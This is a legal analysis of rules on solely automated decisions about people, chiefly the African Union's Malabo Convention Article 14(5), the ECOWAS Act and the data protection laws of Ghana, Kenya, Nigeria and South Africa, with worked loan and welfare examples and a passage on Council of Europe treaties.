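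Uber's contracts with its drivers might have provided such an exception. *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), an analysis by the compliance company Kaamel, notes that the regulator's announcement did not mention whether Uber had invoked one, and that the full decision was still unpublished. The appeal may therefore test how strictly courts read the word "necessary". Uber could argue that it has to stop a suspected fraudster immediately, and the regulator could answer that an employee can decide quickly too.

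The EU's newer Platform Work Directive removes much of this uncertainty for people who work through apps. According to Kaamel, Article 10 requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 entitles the worker to reasons and, on request, a review, normally with a written reply within two weeks. The directive binds member states, which had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

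Another case against Uber could extend Article 22 well beyond deactivations. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a Dutch class action, a foundation representing drivers in seven countries argues that Uber also breaches the article when its software sets their pay and allocates rides. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. Uber could reply that the price of a single ride does not significantly affect a driver. The court would then have to decide whether it can consider the combined effect of thousands of small decisions about the same driver.

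## What does the African Union convention say, and whom does it bind?

The African Union (2014) adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention, on 27 June 2014 in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. It covers electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime. Article 14(5) forbids solely automated decisions about people. Its English wording closely follows the EU's 1995 directive but is stricter because it has no exceptions. It also gives people less recourse because it includes no right to human review. Most African states have not ratified the treaty.

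### One sentence in two languages

The English wording of Article 14(5) of the Convention differs from the French wording in the African Union's *Convention de l'Union Africain sur la Cybersécurité et la Protection des Données* (2014). A court can't simply prefer the English, because Article 38 makes the four original texts, in Arabic, English, French and Portuguese, equally authentic.

| Part of the rule | English | French, in translation | Why it matters |
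|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | A person "shall not be subject to a decision" | Nobody may be concerned by a decision or subjected to its harmful effects | The French may cover only decisions that go against the person |
| Effect | "Legal effects", or one that "significantly affects him/her to a substantial degree" | Legal effects | The French leaves out serious effects that are not legal |
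| Basis | "Solely on automated processing of data" | Solely on automated processing of personal data | The French specifies personal data |
| Purpose | To evaluate "certain personal aspects" | To evaluate certain aspects of his or her personality | Creditworthiness is a personal aspect, but arguably not part of anyone's personality |

The most serious difference between the English and French texts is in the effect a decision must have to be covered. Nobody normally has a legal entitlement to a loan, so a refusal arguably leaves the applicant's legal position unchanged. The English text would still cover the refusal if its effect was serious enough, but the French text might not. Both would probably cover a program that ends a welfare benefit because it rates the claimant as dishonest, since the claimant loses a legal entitlement.

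The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the usual rules for interpreting treaties, presumes that equally authentic texts have the same meaning. If they still conflict after a court has considered the context and drafting history, the court should adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. A borrower could point out that Article 8 states an aim of strengthening fundamental rights, which favours the English version. A lender could reply that only a rule limited to legal effects is consistent with both texts. Courts in Senegal or Togo, which work in French, will presumably start from the French version, which suits the lender.

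### What changed from the 1995 directive

| | EU directive, Article 15 | Malabo Convention, Article 14(5), English text |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A right "not to be subject to" a decision | A person "shall not be subject to" one |
| Effect | Legal or significant | Legal, or significant "to a substantial degree" |
| Examples of what is evaluated | Work performance, creditworthiness, reliability, conduct | None |
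| Exceptions | Contracts; laws with safeguards | None |
| Safeguards | Suitable measures, such as a chance to put one's point of view | None |

The Malabo text does not use the word "right", so it is easier to read as a prohibition than the European version is. European lawyers argued until 2023 about whether people had to invoke their version for it to apply, but the Malabo wording offers little basis for that argument.

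The missing exceptions make the rule very strict. A company in Ghana, which has ratified the Convention, might lend people the equivalent of $20 by phone and score each applicant in seconds. A European lender could try to rely on the GDPR's exceptions for contracts or explicit consent. Article 14(5) has neither exception, so the Ghanaian company could not rely on them even if every customer preferred a fast automated answer. Article 14(2) lists ten exceptions, including written consent and contracts, but they apply only to the ban in Article 14(1) on processing sensitive data.

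Article 9 allows other laws to make exceptions for processing for public security, defence, research and criminal prosecution. A state body such as a police force might therefore have a defence that the phone lender lacks.

Read literally, the rule would require the Ghanaian lender to have an employee with real authority consider every application. That would probably make very small loans unprofitable. I suspect a regulator would try to avoid this result, perhaps by holding that being refused a $20 loan does not affect anybody "to a substantial degree".

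The Convention also gives the borrower no right to have a human intervene, to state her case or to contest the decision. The omission has some logic, since European law attaches those safeguards to automated decisions that it permits, and Article 14(5) permits none. But the borrower needs the safeguards most when a lender ignores the prohibition. The omission also matters if a country adds its own exceptions, because the Convention requires no safeguards for them.

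Two general rights partly fill the gap. Article 18 lets people object to the processing of their data "on legitimate grounds", and Article 19 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. If a lender had confused the borrower with someone who had defaulted, she could make it fix the record. Neither article requires the lender to decide her application again.

### How the drafters reached this wording

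African ministers called for common rules on digital technology in the Oliver Tambo Declaration of November 2009, and the African Union (2011) had a draft by January 2011. The drafters did not start from the EU directive. Their draft contained one rule for court rulings and another for decisions in general.

An undated French draft, the African Union's *Projet de convention de l'Union africaine*, makes the origin of these rules clearer because it divides decisions in the same way as the French parliament did in 1978. A court assessing somebody's behaviour could not base its decision even partly on an automated evaluation of their personality. Other decisions with legal effects could not be based solely on an automated profile or evaluation.

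The rule for courts was meant to stop judges from relying on automated processing to assess a person's behaviour, but the English draft reversed it. The draft provided that no "legal ruling" assessing a person's behaviour "shall serve as grounds for the automated processing of personal data". Taken literally, this would have barred automated processing based on such a ruling.

The African Union then held regional workshops in Libreville, Abidjan and Addis Ababa between November 2011 and June 2012, according to slides published by the Council of Europe. The African Union's *Draft AU Convention Cybercrime* (2012), which officials produced in September 2012, no longer included the rule for courts. Its remaining rule now covered decisions that affect a person "to a substantial degree" as well as those with legal consequences.

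That draft probably explains the odd phrase "significantly affects him/her to a substantial degree" in the adopted text. The drafters seem to have replaced most of the 2012 sentence with the directive's wording, which already had "significantly", but kept "to a substantial degree". If so, they may not have meant to set a higher threshold than Europe's. The final French text, like the French draft, covers only legal effects, so the 2012 addition may never have been made in the French version.

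Much of the public criticism concerned other parts of the treaty. Access Now's *Africa moves towards a common cyber security legal framework* reports that the African Union published a draft for comment in 2013, heard major concerns and revised the text in May 2014. Opponents started an online petition, according to Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024). Citizen Lab's *Civil Society's Proposals on the African Cybersecurity Convention* (2014) describes discussions on Kenyan and Ugandan mailing lists, where objections included one to a clause that would have required someone to judge what was true.

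### Does it cover only sensitive data?

Article 14 is headed "Specific principles for the processing of sensitive data". If the heading limits paragraph 5, the prohibition applies only to decisions that rely on sensitive data. The Convention defines sensitive data broadly, to include data on political and religious opinions, health, race, sex life, legal proceedings and "social measures". Paragraph 1 also lists regional origin, parentage and genetic information.

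The table compares the two readings, using the English text's test for effects.

| Automated decision | If the rule covers only sensitive data | If it covers all personal data |
|---|---|---|
| A lender refuses a loan because of income and late payments | Not covered | Covered |
| A lender refuses the Finnish applicant because of his address, sex, age and mother tongue | Perhaps covered, if his mother tongue reveals ethnic origin | Covered |
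| An agency ends a benefit because a program rates the claimant as dishonest | Perhaps covered, if benefit records concern "social measures" | Covered |
| An employer rejects an applicant because of medical records | Covered | Covered |

The rule's position supports the narrow reading. The Convention puts the rule among the controller's obligations, under a heading about sensitive data. The obvious place for a general protection against automated decisions would have been the separate section on data subjects' rights, Articles 16 to 19.

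But the heading does not fit the rest of Article 14 either. Paragraph 3 deals with journalism, research and art, and paragraph 4 with press law. Paragraph 6 restricts transfers of "personal data" to countries outside the African Union. If the heading limited that paragraph, a company could send ordinary customer records abroad without meeting its conditions. That would be hard to reconcile with Article 12, which makes national regulators responsible for authorising cross-border transfers of personal data in general. And if paragraph 6 covers all personal data despite the heading, paragraph 5 probably does too.

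The wording of paragraph 5 supports the same reading. The English text refers to "data" without qualification, and the French text uses the Convention's general term for personal data. Paragraph 1, by contrast, lists the kinds of data it restricts.

The drafting history is of limited help. In the January 2011 draft and the French draft, the rule was a separate article in a chapter on "certain categories of personal data", a title that also seems to limit the rule. However, the same chapter banned unsolicited marketing that used anyone's personal data, so the title already described the chapter poorly. The final text combined most of these articles into one, with a narrower title.

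The broad reading seems better to me, mainly because the narrow one would greatly weaken paragraph 6. A lender's lawyer would still argue from the heading, and the argument is good enough to make a lawsuit risky for a borrower with little money.

### How would anyone find out?

The prohibition can be enforced only if somebody notices that a company is breaking it. When controllers collect data, Article 16 requires them to tell people such things as the purpose, the recipients and how long they will keep the data, but not whether a program will make a decision. Article 17 lets people ask for their data and its source, but does not expressly entitle them to learn that a decision was automated or how the program reached it.

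Article 17 lets people ask for information that would enable them to "evaluate and object to the processing". A borrower could argue that she can't evaluate a credit score without knowing how the lender calculated it. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but the GDPR, unlike Article 17, expressly mentions the logic of automated decisions.

National regulators are better placed than individuals to discover automated decisions. Article 10 requires most controllers to declare their processing to the regulator, including its purpose and "a general description of its functions", though regulators may exempt common, low-risk processing. Some kinds of processing need authorisation, such as processing biometric data or national identification numbers. Article 12 also requires the regulator to keep a public directory of processing. An official reading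 a lender's declaration might see that software scores applicants and ask who makes the decision, but the declaration need not include that information.

Article 11 requires each state to make its regulator independent. The regulator's members may not serve in government, work as business executives or own shares in technology companies. Under Article 12, the regulator can hear complaints, audit controllers and issue warnings. If a company ignores a formal warning, the regulator can fine it or withdraw its authorisation, and in an emergency the regulator can halt the processing. A regulator could therefore stop a lender from using its scoring system, but Article 12 does not list a power to make the lender have an employee reconsider an individual refusal.

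### Could a person rely on it in court?

The Convention binds states that have ratified it or acceded to it (joined without signing first). Article 8 commits each of them to "establishing a legal framework" for data protection and to punishing violations of privacy. A bank's duty to its customers, for example, will therefore usually come from a national statute.

If a state fails to pass such a law, the Convention gives its residents no procedure for complaining to the African Union. Article 34 covers only disputes between states, which must try to settle them by negotiation, mediation or other peaceful means. Article 32 provides for a monitoring mechanism that would report on each state's progress, but most of the tasks it lists concern cybersecurity. In *The African Union Convention on Cybersecurity*, Orji (2018) was still arguing that a regional mechanism of this kind should be established.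 Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention*, a 2026 campaign page, reports that critics say the Convention has no monitoring mechanism, although Article 32 provides for one.

Whether a borrower could use Article 14(5) in a national court depends first on her country's constitution. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of national law, while in others parliament must pass a law before judges can apply it. Even where the treaty becomes national law on ratification, a court would ask whether the article is complete enough to apply without further legislation.

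The borrower could reasonably argue that it is. Under paragraph 1, states "undertake to prohibit" certain uses of sensitive data, which clearly calls for legislation. Paragraph 5 instead forbids the decision directly. Article 12 also lets regulators warn controllers that breach "obligations resulting from this Convention", which implies that companies can have such obligations.

The lender could answer that Article 8 leaves the legal framework to each state, and that paragraph 5 provides no remedy and does not identify who must comply. It could add that the official texts differ on which decisions are covered. These objections would be weaker if the defendant were a government agency, because the state itself accepted the treaty.

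If the borrower won, the court might annul the refusal, and the lender would then need to involve a person to decide her application lawfully. This route to a human decision would be indirect and probably slow. If any court has applied Article 14(5), its judgment is not widely known.

### Which states have joined?

Article 36 required 15 ratifications before the Convention could enter into force. Senegal deposited the first in August 2016. At a cybercrime forum in October 2018, the African Union Commission, the organisation's executive arm, urged other states to ratify (ENA, *AU Urges Member States to Ratify Malabo Convention*, 2018). Only three states had ratified by then, including Guinea, whose ratification arrived on the day the forum opened.

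Mauritania deposited the fifteenth ratification on 9 May 2023, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023). The Convention entered into force 30 days later, on 8 June 2023, a date that Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) confirms. Diplo wrongly gives the year as 2024, and the African Union's own treaty table, *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, still had no date of entry into force in June 2026.

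The latest available country-by-country list, dated 8 July 2024, shows 21 signatures and 16 ratifications or accessions (African Union, 2024). Eight states had both signed and ratified, and another eight had joined without signing.

| Status on 8 July 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| Ratified or acceded (16) | Angola, Cape Verde, Republic of the Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Mauritania, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Niger, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal, Togo, Zambia |
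| Signed only (13) | Benin, Cameroon, Chad, Comoros, Djibouti, The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Lesotho, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Sudan, Tunisia |
| Neither (26) | Including Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco, Tanzania and Uganda |

The Convention therefore did not bind several of the continent's largest economies, among them Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya. More recent totals conflict. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) still counted 16 ratifications in October 2025. Youth Democracy Cohort gives 20 for 2026 but does not name the states, so 16 is the safer figure.

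Reports on Kenya seem to conflict. In *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance*, Otieno (2025) reported that the Cabinet had approved accession. But Citizen Digital's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* describes technology groups asking the Cabinet to approve ratification. Perhaps the groups asked before the Cabinet acted, or its decision later stalled. Cabinet approval alone would not bind Kenya until the government completed the process and deposited its instrument with the African Union.

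### Calls to ratify and revise it

Chatham House blames the slow progress partly on the decision to combine electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity in one treaty. African countries have generally legislated on data protection and cybersecurity separately, and their definitions of cybercrime differ. A government willing to accept Article 14(5) therefore has to accept the treaty's criminal law provisions too.

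In October 2025 Janet Ramatoulie Sallah-Njie, vice-chairperson of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, urged governments to ratify the Convention to protect people's digital rights. According to allAfrica's *Gambia*, a report on her speech in Banjul, The Gambia had not ratified it either. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) argues that the main problem is not a lack of signatures but that African institutions are not ready to act together on the agreements they already have. The article is about cybercrime, but a data protection regulator without enough staff would have similar trouble checking whether a lender's employees really make decisions.

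Some critics want to change the Convention's text. In *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*, Diallo, an expert in digital law, argues that the Convention needs continual updating. Youth Democracy Cohort reports complaints that it does not require companies to be transparent about their algorithms, and says it needs some adaptation to artificial intelligence. The Kenyan technology groups cite the need for changes as a reason to ratify, since only states that have joined may propose amendments.

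No state appears to have formally proposed changing Article 14(5). The African Union's Assembly would have to adopt any amendment, and 15 states would then have to ratify it under Article 37. The original Convention took almost nine years to get 15 ratifications.

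## What do African regional and national laws add?

Most enforceable rights over automated decisions in Africa come from national statutes, so whether a country has ratified the African Union's convention is a poor guide to what its people can demand. Ghana has ratified it, but Ghanaian data protection law offers no human review to someone refused a loan by an app. Kenya and Nigeria have not ratified it, but in both countries that person could ask for a human to review the decision. West Africa also has an older regional agreement, which binds both Ghana and Nigeria.

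### The West African Act of 2010

Leaders of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) signed a Supplementary Act on personal data in Abuja on 16 February 2010. The Act is "an integral part" of the bloc's treaty and was to take effect once ECOWAS and its members had published it in their official journals (ECOWAS, 2010). It does not call for members to ratify it separately, a step that has delayed the African Union's convention. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, reducing it to 12 members.

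Article 35 contains two rules:

- A court that assesses somebody's behaviour may not base its decision on automated processing that evaluates aspects of their personality.
- A decision with "legal effect" on a person may not be based "solely" on automated processing that profiles them or evaluates aspects of their personality.

The rule for courts is stricter because, like its counterpart in the French law of 1978, it lacks the word "solely". Article 35 is closer to that law, which also had a special rule for courts and no exceptions, than to the EU's 1995 directive. DataGuidance, a legal research service, describes the Act as mirroring the directive to a degree, which may be fair for the Act as a whole. Senegal's data protection law of 2008 already contained the same pair of rules. The African Union's first draft, from January 2011, also treated courts separately, so its drafters may well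 have worked from the West African text.

The first paragraph of Article 35 refers to a "court decision" and the second to any "decision", so a lender would have only a weak argument that the article's heading, "Basis of a Court decision", limits both rules to courts. The Act's requirement of a "legal effect" is a bigger problem for a borrower, because a refused loan may not have one. The French text of the African Union's convention has the same requirement.

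The Act gives her no right to have a human reconsider the decision. Article 39 lets her ask for information that would enable her to contest the processing, and national regulators can suspend processing or fine a company that ignores a formal notice. According to DataGuidance, the region has no regulator of its own. Article 2 leaves each state to build its own legal framework, so she would normally have to rely on national law. If her government had passed no such law, she could try the ECOWAS Court of Justice, which hears human rights complaints from individuals, but she would be suing the state, not the lender.

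The Southern African Development Community (SADC) has only a model data protection law, produced in the early 2010s for its members to adapt. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) points out that this law is not binding. People in member states can rely on its provisions only where their own parliament has enacted them. *African Union, Southern African Development Community and South Africa Legislation review*, by Matamba and Chair, compares the model law's treatment of automated decisions with two others.

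### Four national statutes

All four statutes in the table are in force: Ghana's *Data Protection Act* (2012), Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019), the *Nigeria Data Protection Act* (2023) and South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (2013).

| | Ghana, section 41 | Kenya, section 35 | Nigeria, section 37 | South Africa, section 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rule | Opt-out by written notice, or reconsideration afterwards | A right "not to be subject to" the decision, and reconsideration afterwards | A right "not to be subject to" the decision, with safeguards | A person "may not be subject to" the decision |
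| Exceptions | Anything to do with making or performing a contract; decisions under an enactment; others the minister prescribes | Necessary for a contract; law with safeguards; consent | Necessary for a contract; law with safeguards; consent | Contract, if the person's request is met or there are safeguards; law or code of conduct with safeguards |
| Duty to tell the person that a machine decided | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, in writing, apparently even if an exception applies | None in this section | None in this section |
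| Time limit for reconsideration | 21 days, ambiguously worded | A "reasonable" period | None | None |
| Must a human reconsider? | Not expressly | Yes, if the person asks for that | Yes, on request | Not expressly |

Ghana's section closely follows one in Britain's Data Protection Act 1998, with two important omissions. Under the British Act, a lender's automated refusal was exempt from the rule only if the lender had taken steps to protect the applicant's interests, for instance by letting her make representations. Ghana's section 41(4) keeps the exemption for contracts but drops that condition. The section does not apply at all to a decision made "in the course of considering whether to enter into a contract", so the lender need not even tell the applicant that a program refused her.

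Since the section also excludes decisions made under an enactment, it leaves out most decisions by employers, banks and government offices. It might still cover a private charity's refusal of a grant. The applicant can send the charity a written notice in advance, requiring it not to rely solely on a program. If she has not done so, the charity must tell her as soon as reasonably practicable that a program made the decision, and she can require it to reconsider. The charity then has 21 days to tell her what it intends to do.

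The Act also mentions 21 days from the charity's notification, but it is unclear whether this is her deadline for asking the charity to reconsider or the charity's deadline for doing so. In the British Act it was the individual's deadline, and Ghana's drafters probably meant the same.

The British Act also let people demand a new decision made on some other basis. Section 41 mentions only reconsideration, so the charity could argue that running the program again is enough.

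Kenya's drafters borrowed a procedure for notification and reconsideration from Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 and broadened it. The British Act applied the procedure to decisions authorised by law, while Kenya's applies it whenever a controller or processor makes a solely automated decision with legal or significant effects. The exceptions in section 35(2) of the Kenyan Act remove only the right in subsection (1), so a lender that qualifies for the contract exception must apparently still follow the procedure in subsections (3) and (4).

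Under that procedure, the lender must notify the customer in writing. She may then ask it to reconsider or to "take a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing". The lender must consider any relevant information she sends, comply with her request and tell her the outcome. Asking for a new decision is safer, because a lender asked only to reconsider might do so by automated processing alone, as the Ghanaian charity could.

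The British Act gave people one month to make this request. Kenya's Act lets them make it "after a reasonable period of receipt" of the notification. Kenya's Parliament presumably meant "within" a reasonable period, though the literal wording would require people to wait before asking. The lender's only deadline for responding is "a reasonable period of time", which may be too long for someone who needs the money this week.

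Regulation 22 of Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* of 2021 also requires controllers to tell people when they use automated decision-making, to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to ensure that people can obtain human intervention and express their point of view.

The same regulation creates a possible loophole. *Automated Decision-Making Policies in Africa* (2023), by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, found that the South African, Nigerian and Kenyan statutes do not clearly define automated decision-making. Kenya's regulations, however, define it as a decision made "without any human involvement". A lender could pay a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal and argue that the definition no longer fits. But the definition applies only to regulation 22, so a court could still read "solely" in the Act to include decisions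 that an employee approves without reviewing them.

Nigeria's section 37 resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not require consent to be explicit. Article 22 does not guarantee human intervention when a law authorises the automated decision, but section 37(3) does, because it requires human intervention and the other safeguards whichever exception applies. A commentary published by Mondaq also reads section 37(3) as entitling people to human involvement in such decisions.

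Section 71 of South Africa's law covers decisions that have legal consequences for a person or affect them "to a substantial degree", a phrase the African Union's drafters also used. Its contract exception is closer to the EU's 1995 directive than to the GDPR. If a bank refuses a loan by computer, it must let the applicant make representations and tell her enough about the underlying logic to make them useful. This information requirement goes beyond the directive's article on automated decisions, but the section does not require a person to read her representations. Lawyers disagree about whether section 71 is a prohibition or only a right to object, as Europeans did about Article 22 of the GDPR.

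### One refused loan in three cities

Suppose a market trader uses an app to apply for the equivalent of $200, enough to restock her stall. The app refuses her within seconds because its records link her phone number to an unpaid loan taken out by the number's previous owner. No employee sees her application. Without the loan, she loses a month's trade, so assume the effect on her is significant.

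**In Accra**, she cannot use section 41 of Ghana's Act, because the lender was deciding whether to contract with her. A notice sent before she applied would have failed for the same reason. She can use section 35, which has no exclusion for contracts. It entitles her to her data and to the "logic or rationale" of a solely automated decision that significantly affects her, normally within 40 days of asking.

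The lender may withhold the logic if it is a trade secret, but the record of somebody else's debt is very unlikely to be one. She can demand that the lender correct the record or give her credible evidence for it, and complain to the Data Protection Commission if it does neither. She can also claim compensation if a breach of the Act caused her damage or distress. Once the lender has corrected the record, she can apply again, but the same program will assess her application.

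Her lawyer might point to the African Union's convention, which has no exception for contracts. But Ghanaian courts generally apply a treaty only after Parliament has legislated for it, and Parliament has instead enacted an exception for contracts. A judge could try to interpret section 41 in line with the convention, but the words "This section does not apply" make that reading hard to justify.

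In Nairobi, the lender must tell her in writing that a program made the decision. She can reply with proof of when she acquired the number and ask for a new decision that is not solely automated. The lender must consider her evidence and send her the result. It does not have to approve the loan, and an employee might refuse her for another reason, such as low income.

Kenya's procedure is probably easier for a small lender to follow than the African Union's rule, which has no exceptions. A lender that qualifies for one of Kenya's exceptions pays only to send the notices and to review decisions when customers ask.

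In Lagos, she can obtain human intervention, explain the mistake and contest the refusal. Section 37 does not require the lender to tell her about these rights when it refuses her, or to answer her by any particular date. If she does not realise that a program made the decision, she may try another app instead of contesting the refusal.

Nigerian law gives her better remedies once she complains. The regulator can order the lender to comply with her request, pay her compensation or give up its profits from the violation. For a controller "of major importance", the maximum penalty is 2 per cent of annual gross revenue or ₦10 million, whichever is greater. She can also sue for damages. The ECOWAS Act would add little, because a loan refusal may have no legal effect and Nigeria's constitution requires the National Assembly to enact a treaty before it has the force of law.

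In Nairobi and Lagos she could also argue that the lender should never have left the decision to a program, because the contract exception in both countries, unlike Ghana's, requires automation to be "necessary". A lender handling thousands of small applications a day could fairly reply that automation is necessary, and it might also rely on her consent. Kenya's Act requires the lender to prove that she consented. A court deciding whether she consented freely must consider whether the lender made the loan conditional on processing that it did not need.

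### Enforcement and Ghana's new bill

Nigeria's data protection regulator has replaced the detailed rules in a 2019 regulation with a General Application and Implementation Directive. According to Banwo & Ighodalo's *Synoptic Analysis of the Nigeria Data Protection Act* (2025), it issued the directive on 20 March 2025, to take effect on 19 September. Actions taken under the 2019 regulation remain valid.

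Ghana's Data Protection Commission is expanding its fieldwork, and in August 2026 it unveiled two pickups for enforcement (The Business & Financial Times, *Data Protection Commission steps up enforcement with new vehicles*, 2026). An inspector visiting a lender can check whether it has registered, as the Act requires of every controller. It would take longer to find out whether anyone there reads loan applications, and if no one did, the inspector could not order the lender under section 41 to have someone read them.

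Access Now's *Strengthening data protection in Africa* (2024) lists broad exemptions and regulators' lack of independence among the main problems in implementing African data protection laws. The problem of broad exemptions is unusually severe in Ghana's section 41, because the minister can add to those already in the Act.

The *Data Protection Bill, 2025* (2025), from Ghana's Ministry of Communication, could change the Accra borrower's position if enacted. It contains two provisions on automated decisions that fit together badly. Section 65 largely repeats section 41 of the current law, including the exclusion of contracts. Section 53 is new and requires that "technology-driven decisions impacting data subjects" be explainable, contestable and subject to human oversight.

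Section 53 does not exclude contracts or require that the decision be solely automated, so on its face it covers the trader's loan. It would even cover a refusal by an employee who followed a program's advice. The lender would reply that Parliament dealt with contracts in section 65, and that a specific rule should prevail over a general one. Even if the trader won that argument, the lender might satisfy the "human oversight" requirement by having an engineer monitor the system. She would do better to rely on "contestable", although the bill does not specify who must hear her challenge or whether it must be a person.

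Section 65 of the draft is also carelessly worded. It adds a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that "affects" a person, even if the effect is not significant, and it lists spam filtering and automatically generated invoices as automated processing. Read literally, the right might therefore cover an email program that sends a message to the junk folder. Companies would have good reason to ask Parliament to restore the word "significantly".

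Two other changes would help the trader whichever reading prevailed. The lender would have 21 working days, instead of the current 40 days, to answer her request for data and reasons, and 72 hours to respond to a complaint. The trade secrets exclusion would remain.

None of this is law. In March 2026, Marfo's *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the government was still developing a bill on AI, automated decisions and data transfers, so the 2025 text may change. Telecoms Chamber's *Ghana to Regulate AI and Deepfakes Under New Data Protection Bill* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee urged ministers to bring the bill to the House without delay. The 2012 Act still appeared to be in force on 1 December 2026, when The New Statesman's *Ghanaian MPs propose bill to restrict medical data transfers* (2026) reported on a separate proposal by six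 MPs to amend it.

### What the continental policies add

The African Union's Data Policy Framework (2022) and Continental AI Strategy (2024) are soft law that advises governments on writing their own rules for data and AI.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors how states apply the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, has been more direct about human control. Its Resolution 473 of February 2021 called on states to keep AI and robotics with far-reaching consequences for people under meaningful human control, and proposed making this a human rights principle. Unlike the Charter, the resolution is not binding, though a lawyer could cite it when arguing about what the Charter requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the concern is whether anyone can stop the machine. A government could meet that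 standard for a credit-scoring system by giving the system's operators a way to turn it off, even if the trader still had nobody to tell that the debt was not hers.

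## What have other international bodies proposed?

Three treaties drafted outside the EU and the African Union deal with automated decisions about people, and none appears to be in force. Two come from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The third comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards. The OECD, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly have also adopted non-binding texts on artificial intelligence.

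### A chance to be heard

The Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018) would turn Convention 108, which is in force, into Convention 108+. Article 9(1)(a) of the amended treaty would add a right for every individual not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them "without having his or her views taken into consideration".

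Article 9 of Convention 108+ sets out a different kind of right from the GDPR's prohibition. It allows an organisation to leave a significant decision to a program as long as the organisation considers the person's views. The article does not mention human intervention.

Suppose a welfare office in Moldova uses a program to look for undeclared income, and the program is about to end a woman's disability benefit because it mistakenly counted her sister's wages as hers. The office would have to consider her reply, but it is unclear whether an official would have to read it. The treaty's explanatory report, which guides interpretation but is not binding, calls for a meaningful opportunity for people to make their case, including a chance to show that data are wrong before they are used. Having an official read her reply is the obvious way to provide that, but a program that checked her reply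 against payroll records and corrected the mistake might arguably do so too.

The right does have one advantage over the GDPR's human review, which a person can normally request only after the decision is made. On the explanatory report's reading, the woman could give her views while she was still receiving her benefit. She could also use Article 9(1)(c), which lets people learn the reasoning behind data processing when someone applies its results to them. Otherwise, she might not know that her sister's wages were the problem.

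Article 9(2) of Convention 108+ removes the right to be heard if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A welfare office usually acts under a statute, so this exception could easily cover its decisions. Article 11 permits further exceptions for purposes such as national security and criminal investigations, if they are necessary and proportionate. The convention has no exception for contracts or consent, but a bank would hardly need one, because it could comply by adding a comment box to its loan application and making sure that a person, or perhaps a computer program, took the comments into account.

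The treaty needs 38 ratifications, and Moldova became the 34th state to ratify on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Dutch government's record of changes, Overheid.nl's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, lists only two other ratifications since the end of 2023, by Greece and Monaco in March 2025. At that pace, the remaining four ratifications would take until about 2029.

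The delay matters less because Convention 108+ requires a state to bring its own law into line by the time it ratifies. The Moldovan claimant would therefore rely mainly on a national statute in any case. Many of the other ratifying states belong to the EU, where the GDPR already gives people more protection.

### Remedies under the Framework Convention on AI

The European Union ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, the Moldovan capital, on the day Moldova ratified Convention 108+, another Council of Europe treaty (Council of Europe, 2026). The Framework Convention, open for signature since 5 September 2024, aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on AI.

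The Framework Convention places duties on states and contains no right to a human decision. Two of its articles come near the subject.

Article 14 requires each state to make "accessible and effective remedies" available when AI systems cause violations of human rights. People must have an effective way to complain to an authority. They must also get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by the use of the system", which covers more decisions than the "solely automated" test in data protection law. If an official in the Moldovan welfare office had signed the letter on the program's advice, the claimant could still ask for the information.

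Article 15, on procedural safeguards, requires states to ensure that affected people have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". The article does not list these protections, but the explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of what they should include. States must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, but the article gives them no right to ask for a person instead.

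Both articles contain qualifications that give governments a lot of discretion. Article 14 applies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", and Article 15 refers to safeguards "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law". A government could therefore argue that it owes the claimant a human reviewer only if another law already requires one. Her lawyer would answer that the word "effective" must add something, and that a complaint process is not effective if nobody reads the complaint. That argument has some merit, but a court would have to confirm it.

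Many refusals would not reach the threshold, because they do not obviously affect a human right. The Finnish applicant could point to discrimination by sex and language. A person who was refused a loan because their phone number once belonged to a bad debtor would find it harder to name the right at stake, and would probably have to rely on privacy.

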